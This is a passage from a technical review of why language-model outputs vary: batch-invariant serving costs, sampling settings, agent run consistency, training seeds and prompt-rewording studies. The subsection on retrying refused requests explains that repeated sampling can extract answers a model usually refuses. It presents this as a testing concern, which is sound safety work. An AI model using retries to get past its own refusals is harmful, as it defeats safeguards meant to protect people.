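Two studies also found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues kept the chip the same and ran each test question alongside other questions, and found that probabilities varied more in large batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at the same batch size, and found that probabilities varied more when that batch size was small. Operators can't use either result to choose a batch size.

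### The cost of repeatable serving

A batch-invariant kernel is slower because it can't switch to whichever method is fastest at the moment. Thinking Machines Lab measured how long a single GPU took to answer 1,000 requests with a small Qwen model. Standard vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, took 26 seconds. A first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard version.

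Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% in the deterministic mode of SGLang, another open program for serving models. SGLang's developers recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It also accepts a seed for each request, so even random sampling gives the same text again.

Figures from 2026 for the slowdown caused by deterministic output vary widely, partly because some measure delay and others measure the number of tokens a server produces per second. Gond and colleagues' server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required deterministic output, because the whole batch then had to use slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on large models.

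Three newer methods avoid much of this cost:

- Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed and then recheck it in groups of a fixed size, only for the requests that need it. If a token doesn't match, the software goes back and continues from the last one that did. More than half of the requests never had to go back.
- Zhao and colleagues fill empty places in the batch with dummy tokens, so that its size is always the same while the model writes its answers. This produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits busy servers, because with a single real request nearly all the work goes into dummies.
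- Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the settings that depend on the batch. In November 2026 they reported 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Some developers report even smaller slowdowns. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that delay rose by about 1.8%, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a major Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". Both developers wrote kernels for their own systems, so a company that installs standard software may not match these figures. It can still try the option easily, since vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips.

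A deterministic mode may also fail to make results identical. Besides changing the batch size, servers split long prompts into pieces and reuse earlier calculations when two prompts begin the same way. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied all of these in *Vosti*. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison with a Llama model, but with Google's Gemma3-4B, both that mode and SGLang's equivalent produced mismatches in every category. Qin and colleagues compared the complete list of token scores bit by bit, which is stricter than comparing texts, so many of these mismatches might never change a word. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it ran more slowly than either program's default mode, and its guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the type of chip or the number format.

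### What a release decision can take from this

Atil and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, run on a commercial service, gave the same answer all ten times on only 22% of the college mathematics questions. When they ran the model on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its output became deterministic. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the service rather than the model. Repeating identical prompts through one provider tests the provider as well as the model, so an operator should run its tests on the service it intends to use, at realistic load.

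The model still has some influence on these differences. Fu and colleagues found similar rounding effects in all the models they tested, and concluded that models differ in how often near-ties occur and how long their answers are. Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties were common in reasoning models, which also write the longest texts. Developers might be able to reduce near-ties through training, which *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explores.

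Deterministic serving does not make a model better at its job. Suppose an airline's agent is almost equally likely to approve or deny a refund. With batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding, the same message will always get the same decision, but a customer who describes the same situation in slightly different words may still get the opposite one.

This creates a loophole in any release rule based on consistency. If the operator of Model B made every part of the system deterministic, including the tools, the model would either always pass or always fail each task. It would then score a perfect outcome consistency of 1 on identical prompts, the same as Model A, but still fail about 40% of tasks. Testers can prevent this by rewording the requests. They should compare task results instead of the wording of responses, so that they don't penalise harmless differences in phrasing.

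A deterministic assistant may be useful to an operator when a customer disputes a refused refund, because the operator can rerun the saved conversation on the same system and reproduce the refusal. On an ordinary server, the second run might approve the refund because fewer people were using the service at the time.

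## Differences between repeated runs with random sampling

Rounding on a busy server matters mostly under greedy decoding. When the software draws tokens at random, two runs of the same request can diverge at almost any word, whatever the hardware. A company can use these differences to find some errors without an answer key, because if an agent gives two conflicting answers to a factual question, at least one of them is wrong.

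### What the seed and the temperature change

The sampling seed affects only which tokens the software draws, while the temperature changes their probabilities. The chance that two runs with different seeds pick the same next word is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible words. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, this chance is 91% at a temperature of 0.1, 46% at 0.5 and 33% at 1.

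At most positions in a text, two runs are likely to pick the same token, but the chance of a difference grows with length. If two runs have a 99% chance of picking the same token each time, the chance that they still match after 100 tokens is 0.99^100, or 37%. After 500 tokens it is below 1%. Two long answers will therefore nearly always differ in wording. Their results will differ only if the model was nearly as likely to reach one as the other.

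Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested how temperature affects agents that look up facts. Four models answered 20 questions five times each at three temperatures. The table gives the average number of distinct action sequences per question, where an action sequence is the ordered list of steps an agent took in one run.

| Model | Sequences at 0 | Sequences at 0.3 | Sequences at 0.7 | Accuracy at the three settings |
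|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 82–83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 85–87% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 85–87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 75–76% |

A higher temperature mostly produced more routes to an answer but barely changed accuracy. However, the test is too small to detect an effect of a few points, and in a separate test the older GPT-4o was 9 points more accurate at a temperature of zero. Llama still took 2.3 different routes at zero, so something other than random draws must have made its runs differ. Rounding on the server is one possible cause.

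### Settings that users can no longer change

The GPT-5 row may not show the effect of temperature at all. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature set for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. If Mehta's temperature settings were similarly ignored, every GPT-5 run used a temperature of 1, which would explain why the three GPT-5 results are so close.

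At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first produced the same action sequence in more than 99% of runs. Mehta found that the service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. With top-p set to 0.95, Gemini's runs varied about as much as those of other models, so the first result had overstated the agent's consistency.

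The large developers are now withdrawing the setting from many of their models:

- According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave the temperature out of their requests, and some values return an error.
- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature unless they switch the model's reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.
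- Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature among the deprecated settings that developers should remove. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom value.

A fixed seed is only a partial substitute, because Google's *Content generation parameters* promises no more than a "best effort" at repeating a response, and Microsoft makes a similar promise. A company that runs an open model on its own servers still controls both settings. Other operators have to measure how much runs differ at the developer's setting and design their service accordingly.

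### How a small difference grows in an agent

An unusual word often has little effect on the rest of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change the model's next input. Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. One run searches for the film, and another searches for a person the model predicts is its director. The searches return different pages, and each page becomes part of the prompt for the next step. The two runs then differ in their token probabilities as well as their random draws, and a few steps later they may be retrieving pages about different people.

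Mehta's main experiment used questions of this kind from the HotpotQA benchmark. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the agent has to find among eight irrelevant ones. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give a final answer. The same four models answered 200 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Newer models have replaced all four, so the patterns in the results are now more useful than the scores.

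Llama's runs had separated by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs separated early and 85.8% of the time where they separated later. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the rest of the run. In all four models, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences, partly because each extra step is another chance for runs to differ.

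### How well agreement predicts a right answer

Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the model's ten runs on it used at most two different action sequences, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The adjusted gaps in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Sequences in ten runs | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, inconsistent | Gap in points | Gap adjusted for difficulty |
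|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 33 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 18 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45 | 16 |

The raw gaps are large, but a hard question can make a model's answers both vary between runs and be wrong. To control for difficulty, Mehta sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard ones, and measured the gap within each group. The last column shows the average of those three gaps, weighted by group size. Difficulty accounts for more than half of the raw gap for Llama, about two-thirds for Gemini, three-quarters for GPT-5 and all of it for Claude.

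Mehta says the gap remains after controlling for difficulty. It does for three models, but at a fraction of its original size. The adjustment is rough because some comparisons use fewer than ten questions. A model's own results also count towards the difficulty score, which could hide part of a real link.

On hard questions, consistent answers were not reliably correct. Of 61 such answers, 52 were marked wrong, though about 30% of those 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Kelly Osbourne" because the answer key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With more lenient scoring, consistent answers to hard questions were again more accurate than inconsistent ones, by 9 to 16 points.

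The raw gap is the relevant one for an operator watching a live agent. The operator doesn't know how hard the next question is, so disagreement between runs is a useful warning even if it only reveals that the question is hard. For a developer who hopes to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent, the adjusted gap is the relevant one, and it is much less encouraging.

Even as a warning, disagreement between runs misses many wrong answers. Mehta measures its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect warning gives 1. The best warning for each model had an AUROC between 0.62 (Claude) and 0.78 (Gemini).

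The following counts are calculated from the published rates. With Gemini, a rule that flagged every question with more than four action sequences would flag 43 of the 200 questions, including 31 of the 57 with a wrong majority answer. With Claude, a rule based on how widely the final answers were spread would flag 88 questions and catch 21 of 33 errors. Checking 88 of Claude's answers at random would catch about 15 on average.

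Asking a model how sure it is takes less computation than comparing repeated runs. Mehta had three of the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run, on 100 questions. The ratings had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement between five runs. Combining the two measures did not help.

### Majority voting and answering only on agreement

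A company that runs an agent three times on each question can take the most common answer. Or it can accept an answer only when all three runs agree, and pass the other questions to a person.

Voting and accepting only unanimous answers both help Model B, which is right 60% of the time on every question. For simplicity, each question here has only one possible wrong answer. At least two of three runs are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. All three runs are right 21.6% of the time and wrong 6.4% of the time, so if the company accepts only unanimous answers, it answers 28% of the questions and gets 77% of those right. Neither method helps Model A, because its runs always agree.

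Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs, voting lowers that to 35%, so losses on hard questions cancel some of the gains on easier ones.

The table shows the results of three runs in Mehta's experiment. The last column, again calculated from the published figures, shows how often a single run was right on the questions where the three runs did not all agree.

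| Model | One run | Majority of three | Unanimous answers | Share of questions answered | One run, on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting added at most 2 points. Answering only when the runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. Mehta contrasts the small gains from voting with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier research, where models solved arithmetic and common-sense problems in a single reply. The proposed explanation is that a wrong early search commits an agent to a wrong path, so the same error recurs across runs and wins the vote. This is plausible, but the earlier research used different models and tasks, and either could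 explain part of the difference.

Voting produces an answer to every question, while the agreement rule left 35% to 46% of them unanswered, and a single run would have been right on most of those. The rule suits a company that has staff to answer the remaining questions and for which a wrong answer is expensive. The three runs together cost 3 to 15 cents per question.

Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. Mehta counts a question as consistently wrong if the ten runs used at most two different action sequences and the majority answer was wrong. This was true of 20 of Claude's 33 errors (61%) but only 11 of Llama's 44 (25%). Llama therefore had the most to gain from both methods, and it gained the most. Requiring five runs to agree instead of three raised Claude's accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-5's from 88.1% to 90.2%, and both models answered fewer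 questions.

Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, and disagreement between its runs revealed less about its errors than it did for the other three. Four models are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds more widely, disagreement will become less useful as a warning of errors as models become more consistent.

Gemini's results are harder to explain. Its action sequences separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's, but agreement between its final answers was almost useless for this. Its runs seem to have often reached the same wrong answer through different action sequences. Accepting only the questions on which its ten runs used at most two sequences would have left 122 of the 200 questions, with 86.5% accuracy. An operator should therefore test whether differences in action sequences or in final answers signal errors in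 its own model, and budget for more than three runs.

### Retrying a refused request

Repeated runs can also help someone get a model to do what it should refuse. Refusals are randomly sampled like any other reply, so a model that usually refuses a request may comply with a different seed.

Suppose two models each refuse 95% of the time on a set of 100 forbidden requests. The first always refuses the same 95 requests and always answers the other 5, so people who retry never get answers to more than those 5. The second has a 95% chance of refusing each request each time it is tried. Someone who tries each request ten times can expect at least one answer to about 40 of the 100, since 1 − 0.95^10 is 0.40. As with Models A and B, a tester needs repeated runs to tell the two apart. Even ten runs per request would miss harmful outputs that occur once in many thousands of runs.

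### Rankings from a single run

Many benchmark scores come from one run of each task. To see how misleading such scores can be, Mehta drew one of the ten runs at random for every question and model, ranked the four models, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the repetitions, the ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs.

Claude led GPT-5 by 1.9 points and Llama led Gemini by 1.5, while nearly 6 points separated the two pairs. If each close pair changed places about 16% of the time, that would be enough to produce the 29.3%, so the figure doesn't mean that single runs often put a weak model ahead of a strong one. The ranking from all the runs is also uncertain, because a different set of 200 questions could reverse gaps this small.

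The ranking of the models by consistency may be more stable. Mehta also ran the models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. The number of steps varied between runs by 18% of its mean for Claude, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini and 69% for Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. Mehta infers that consistency is a stable property of a model. Two benchmarks would rank four models in the same order by chance one time in 24, so the result is suggestive. It also concerns only the number of steps, not whether the fixes worked.

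### Different tools and different details

An agent that acts on a company's systems chooses a tool, such as one that sends email, and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much the choice of tool and the arguments vary between repeated runs. Each of six models attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so every difference between a model's runs of the same task came from the model.

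The choice of tools was fairly stable, with pairs of runs averaging 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same tools in the same order. On average, 69% of the argument details were identical in two matching steps. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Only the choice of tools predicted success. Combinations of model and task with a tool score of at least 0.90 succeeded in 90.2% of runs, while the others succeeded in 61.2%. For arguments, the correlation with success was 0.12, which could be due to chance. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless and recommends testing which tools an agent calls rather than what it writes.

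Part of this result follows from the scoring rules. A run could succeed only if the agent called every required tool, so any run that skipped one failed by definition. The rules for arguments were looser. When the task was to tell Alice that a meeting had moved to 3pm, the email had to go to Alice and mention 3pm, but the agent could phrase it freely. Many of the differences in arguments were differences in phrasing that the rules allowed. A correlation of 0.12 across roughly a hundred combinations is also compatible with a true value near 0.3, about what Yagubyan found for tools.

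If a test only checks which tool an agent calls, an airline's agent can get a perfect score while entering a different refund amount on every run. The airline should also check that amounts, dates and recipients are exactly right.

Vague requests clearly reduced argument consistency, from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The differences between models on this measure were small enough to be chance. Yagubyan therefore advises companies to clarify their tasks before they switch models. Operators can clarify the instructions they write themselves, but not their customers' requests.

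Yagubyan also suggests a low-compute alarm that compares an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run, because 60% of first differences arose there. But most tasks needed only two or three calls, so there was little room for differences to start later. Mehta tested a similar signal on longer runs and found that agreement at the second step was a poor predictor of whether the majority answer would be right (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance).

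### The training seed

Two models that differ only in their training seed can give different answers even without random sampling. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured this for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a task, in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks.

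On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the five models had an average accuracy of 85%, and their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. (Zhou and colleagues call this figure the variance, but their formula takes the square root.) On average, pairs of these models gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. Repeated runs of one model similarly get nearly equal scores but make different errors.

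Other tasks were far less stable. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 18 points, which suggests that some of the five training runs failed altogether. Zhou and colleagues report that on a task called MRPC, average accuracy was 90% but pairs of models were both correct on 52% of examples. These figures cannot both be right, because two models that are each correct on 90% of examples must both be correct on at least 80%. The study covers only one small model, so its results don't show how much today's assistants would vary.

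A developer deciding on a release can remove this variation by choosing one of the trained models. But if the developer picks the model with the best test score, part of its lead is probably luck, and it will likely score lower on new questions.

The variation appears again when the developer replaces the model. At the rate seen on BoolQ, a successor with the same accuracy would get wrong about 2.6% of the questions that the old model got right, and would answer correctly about as many that the old model got wrong. An airline that had listed the requests Model A could handle would need to retest the whole list.

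## Differences caused by rewording the request

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's results when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Two airline customers who want the same thing will rarely type the same message, so deterministic serving doesn't remove this variation.

Published figures on prompt sensitivity often mix three kinds of change. A formatting change keeps the words but alters spacing, capital letters or labels on the answer options. A paraphrase makes the same request in other words or in another order. A slight change of meaning, such as adding "roughly" to an instruction, shouldn't count as prompt sensitivity, because a good model ought to respond to it.

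### Who decides that two requests are the same

Rabanser and colleagues treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request, which they are at a company that sells a single subscription. At a phone company, a customer might want to end an expensive plan but keep the number. "Cancel" could also mean stopping the next renewal, while "end" could mean losing access today. Only someone who knows the company's products and customers can tell whether an agent that treats the two messages differently has made a mistake.

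Researchers rely on general rules instead. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rewrite if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. By that rule, the two messages are equivalent if both should leave the company's database in the same state. The rule also allows changes that go beyond rewording, such as adding an emotional phrase.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test. A language model wrote paraphrases and checked that each asked for the same information, and a second program checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People then compared about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing.

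*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method must stay fixed. Single words can matter too. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of creative writing about an imaginary creature, replaces "creature" with "organism" but avoids "extraterrestrial", which would encourage stranger answers, and "animal", which would limit their range.

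### Early findings

The first large studies found that rewording a request could greatly change a model's results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cao and colleagues reported a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with the worst. The larger Llama-2 chat models were no less sensitive to wording than the smaller ones.

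Some of the 45-point gap may be due to chance. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that Cao and colleagues measured sensitivity request by request, so the worst wording can differ from one request to the next. Picking the best and worst wording separately for each request also produces a large gap by chance. Suppose Model B passes any task 60% of the time, regardless of wording, and is run once on each of ten wordings per task. At least one of the ten runs passes on 99.99% of tasks, and all ten pass on 0.6%.

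In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models with ten prompts that were not designed to raise or lower scores. They report that paraphrasing moved accuracy by up to 10% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, although their detailed results range from 1.3% to 15.2%. That range excludes one prompt, which told the model to reply with a single letter and sharply lowered every model's score.

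Some of the ten prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and others didn't. Those are different requests by the standard of *Hidden Measurement Error*, so part of the range probably reflects the benefit of reasoning.

Nalbandyan and colleagues also measured how often two prompts led to the same answer, right or wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama-3 70B but slightly less consistent, with a score of 70.8% compared with 72%.

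### Was the scoring at fault?

A model that answers "the second option" may be right, but a program that searches for the letter B will mark it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring errors like this account for much of the reported sensitivity to rewording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates (fixed wordings placed around each question). They scored the responses first with conventional rules and then with a second language model, which judged whether each response matched the correct answer.

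The largest contrast came from Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the conventional rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the true range was probably 1.7. Rankings of the four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

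A model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

For the multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed two things at once. The conventional method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, whereas the judge evaluated text that the model had written. The comparison shows that the old scores were a poor guide to written answers, but it can't show how much of the difference came from rigid matching.

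Their own human check also found considerable sensitivity to wording. People, rather than a scoring program, marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on the other 27% the result depended on the template. The share that changed was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The low figure for SimpleQA is weak evidence of robustness to rewording, because the model tested, GPT-4.1-mini, was probably wrong under every template on most of those questions. Faghih and colleagues found it to be right on only about 16% of such questions.

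Model judges can be sensitive to wording as well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges chose between responses under two versions of the judging instructions. One judge's majority choice stayed the same on eight of ten questions, and the other's on seven. The sample is tiny, and choosing the better response is harder than checking one against an answer key.

### Steady averages, changing answers

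Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models under greedy decoding. They graded answers in ways that allowed for differences in phrasing, so the objection about rigid matching applies much less here. On the two tests of facts, they graded each answer as right, wrong or a refusal. Average accuracy usually shifted by less than 5 points, but many individual results changed.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with more than one result |
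|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 39.2% |

Some of this may come from faulty paraphrases that changed the problem. On school mathematics, all 13 models, strong and weak, lost between 3 and 7 points on average. Most of the loss disappeared when Faghih and colleagues took each model's most common result across the wordings. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern. If 2% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had ten, 18% of questions would have at least one faulty version. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges didn't change their conclusions, but for strong models the share of unstable questions is best read as an upper limit.

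Romanou and colleagues separated paraphrases from other changes. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing within words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
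| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions barely lowered scores, except for GPT-5, while typos lowered every model's score. A language model wrote the paraphrases in tidy, standard English, unlike what real customers write, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this style may have made the questions easier.

They also attribute up to half of a model's variance to changes in the prompt. They ran each version only once, so this share includes any differences between repeated runs, and they call it an upper bound. For models that sample their answers, Wang's curves imply that repeating one wording accounts for a similar share.

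To isolate the effect of wording, a tester has to run each version of the request several times. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%, so a tester with one run per prompt could easily have mistaken chance for an effect of wording. Several of the prompts changed the task, for example by giving the model a creative persona, so the 36% doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

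Newer models may be less sensitive to rewording, at least on average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Two other models had to approve each reworded prompt, and 262 of 285 passed. Rewording did not change how often the models put the living subject first by a statistically reliable amount. This comparison would miss changes in individual decisions that cancelled each other out.

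### Two studies with strong conclusions

Alkaeed tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on original and reworded medical exam questions, with 100 samples per condition. The rate of valid responses was 98% to 99% with the original questions, about 96% after changes of vocabulary and 93% to 95% after changes of sentence structure. Alkaeed concludes that rewording makes medical models unsafe, although anything above 90% counts as "very stable" on the study's own scale.

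The study is also unclear about what it measured. It defines the rate as the share of valid responses, but in a worked example it counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure on the same measure. One substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument), so a drop of a few points could come from damaged questions. The experiment adds little support for the worry about medical advice, though the worry is reasonable.

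In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, making 132,000 prompts with the originals. A second model answered them all, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied less between variants. The link was strong (an R² of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit), and Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law.

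The design alone would produce much of that link between low averages and wide spread. Some variants added irrelevant trivia or deliberate ambiguity, which can both lower the average and widen the spread. Scores also stop at 100, so they can't vary much for an instruction whose average is near the top. The judge was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences, which spreads out the scores of answers of nearly equal quality.

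Xie and colleagues then rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit instructions. In code writing, this cut the standard deviation of one measure of word overlap by 40.7%, and the judge's average score rose from 77 to 83. In creative writing, the judge's average fell from 79 to 73. In one example, they changed a request to sort a list into a request for a particular sorting method. The answers agree more because the new prompt asks for something more definite. Rewriting prompts this way is useful for people who write them, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording.

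### A mathematical account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask why two prompts with the same meaning give different probabilities. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before it predicts a token. Call the lists for two prompts *h*₀ and *h*₁, and let *p* be the probability of a particular next token. For small differences between the lists,

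|change in log *p*| ≤ (size of the gradient at *h*₀) × (distance between *h*₀ and *h*₁), approximately.

The gradient measures how quickly log *p* changes as the numbers change. If either factor is close to zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability.

In an image classifier, the representations of pictures of the same kind of object tended to move closer together through most of the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, the representations of prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the gradient of a token's log-probability were 0.01 in the last layer, the log-probability could change by up to about 0.7, enough to double or halve the token's probability.

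When the limit is high, a large change is possible but may not happen, and the approximation is less reliable at large distances. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the two lists to match at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. Typos moved the lists further than paraphrases did, which fits the results of Romanou and colleagues. The largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models behave the same way.

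### Training a model to ignore wording

A developer can train a model on several phrasings of each example, but different phrasings may change the same parameter in opposite directions. Sadrieh found this for 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model. Averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth because opposing changes partly cancelled out.

One proposed remedy discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction with the largest total adjustment for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. This roughly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, but had no such advantage on two models with 8 billion parameters. This may be because Sadrieh trained the larger models through small add-on components. The larger models already varied much less than the small ones.

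Greater consistency didn't always mean better answers. On four of six difficult examples sampled, the treated model gave the same answer under every phrasing, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The measured effect of rewording also depends on how answers are scored. Sadrieh mainly measured word overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise a correct answer that uses different words. When the models only had to rank a list of possible answers, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank. Hua and colleagues found that scoring by probabilities exaggerated sensitivity, while Sadrieh found that it hid some, so we can't tell from these results which method is fairer in general.

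### Average, spread and worst case

Suppose testers word each of 100 requests in four ways and try them on two hypothetical models. Model D passes the same 90 requests with each of the first three wordings but only 50 of those with the fourth. Model E passes 80 requests with each wording, but a different 20 fail each time.

| Model | Average | Best wording | Worst wording | Requests passed with all four wordings |
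|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| E | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The spread between wordings is 40 points for Model D and zero for Model E, yet wording changes the result on more requests for Model E. Sadrieh found that comparing the best and worst templates missed, on average, 54% of the variation within individual examples. A small spread is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't affect a model's results.

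An operator who uses one fixed prompt, for example to sort incoming invoices, should care mainly about that prompt's accuracy. The operator can try several wordings, keep the best and get 90% accuracy from Model D, but should then check that wording on new tasks. The other wordings matter again when the operator changes models, because earlier work cited by Hua and colleagues found no format that was best for every model.

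An operator whose customers write their own requests can't choose the wording, so it needs the average, weighted by how often customers write in each way, and the lowest result among the common styles. If Model D's fourth wording is typical of people writing in a second language, half of their requests will fail, which can't be seen from the 80% average. The share of requests passed with every wording shows how often two customers with the same problem could get different outcomes. Like pass^k, this share can't rise as testers add wordings, so it means little unless they also report how many they used.

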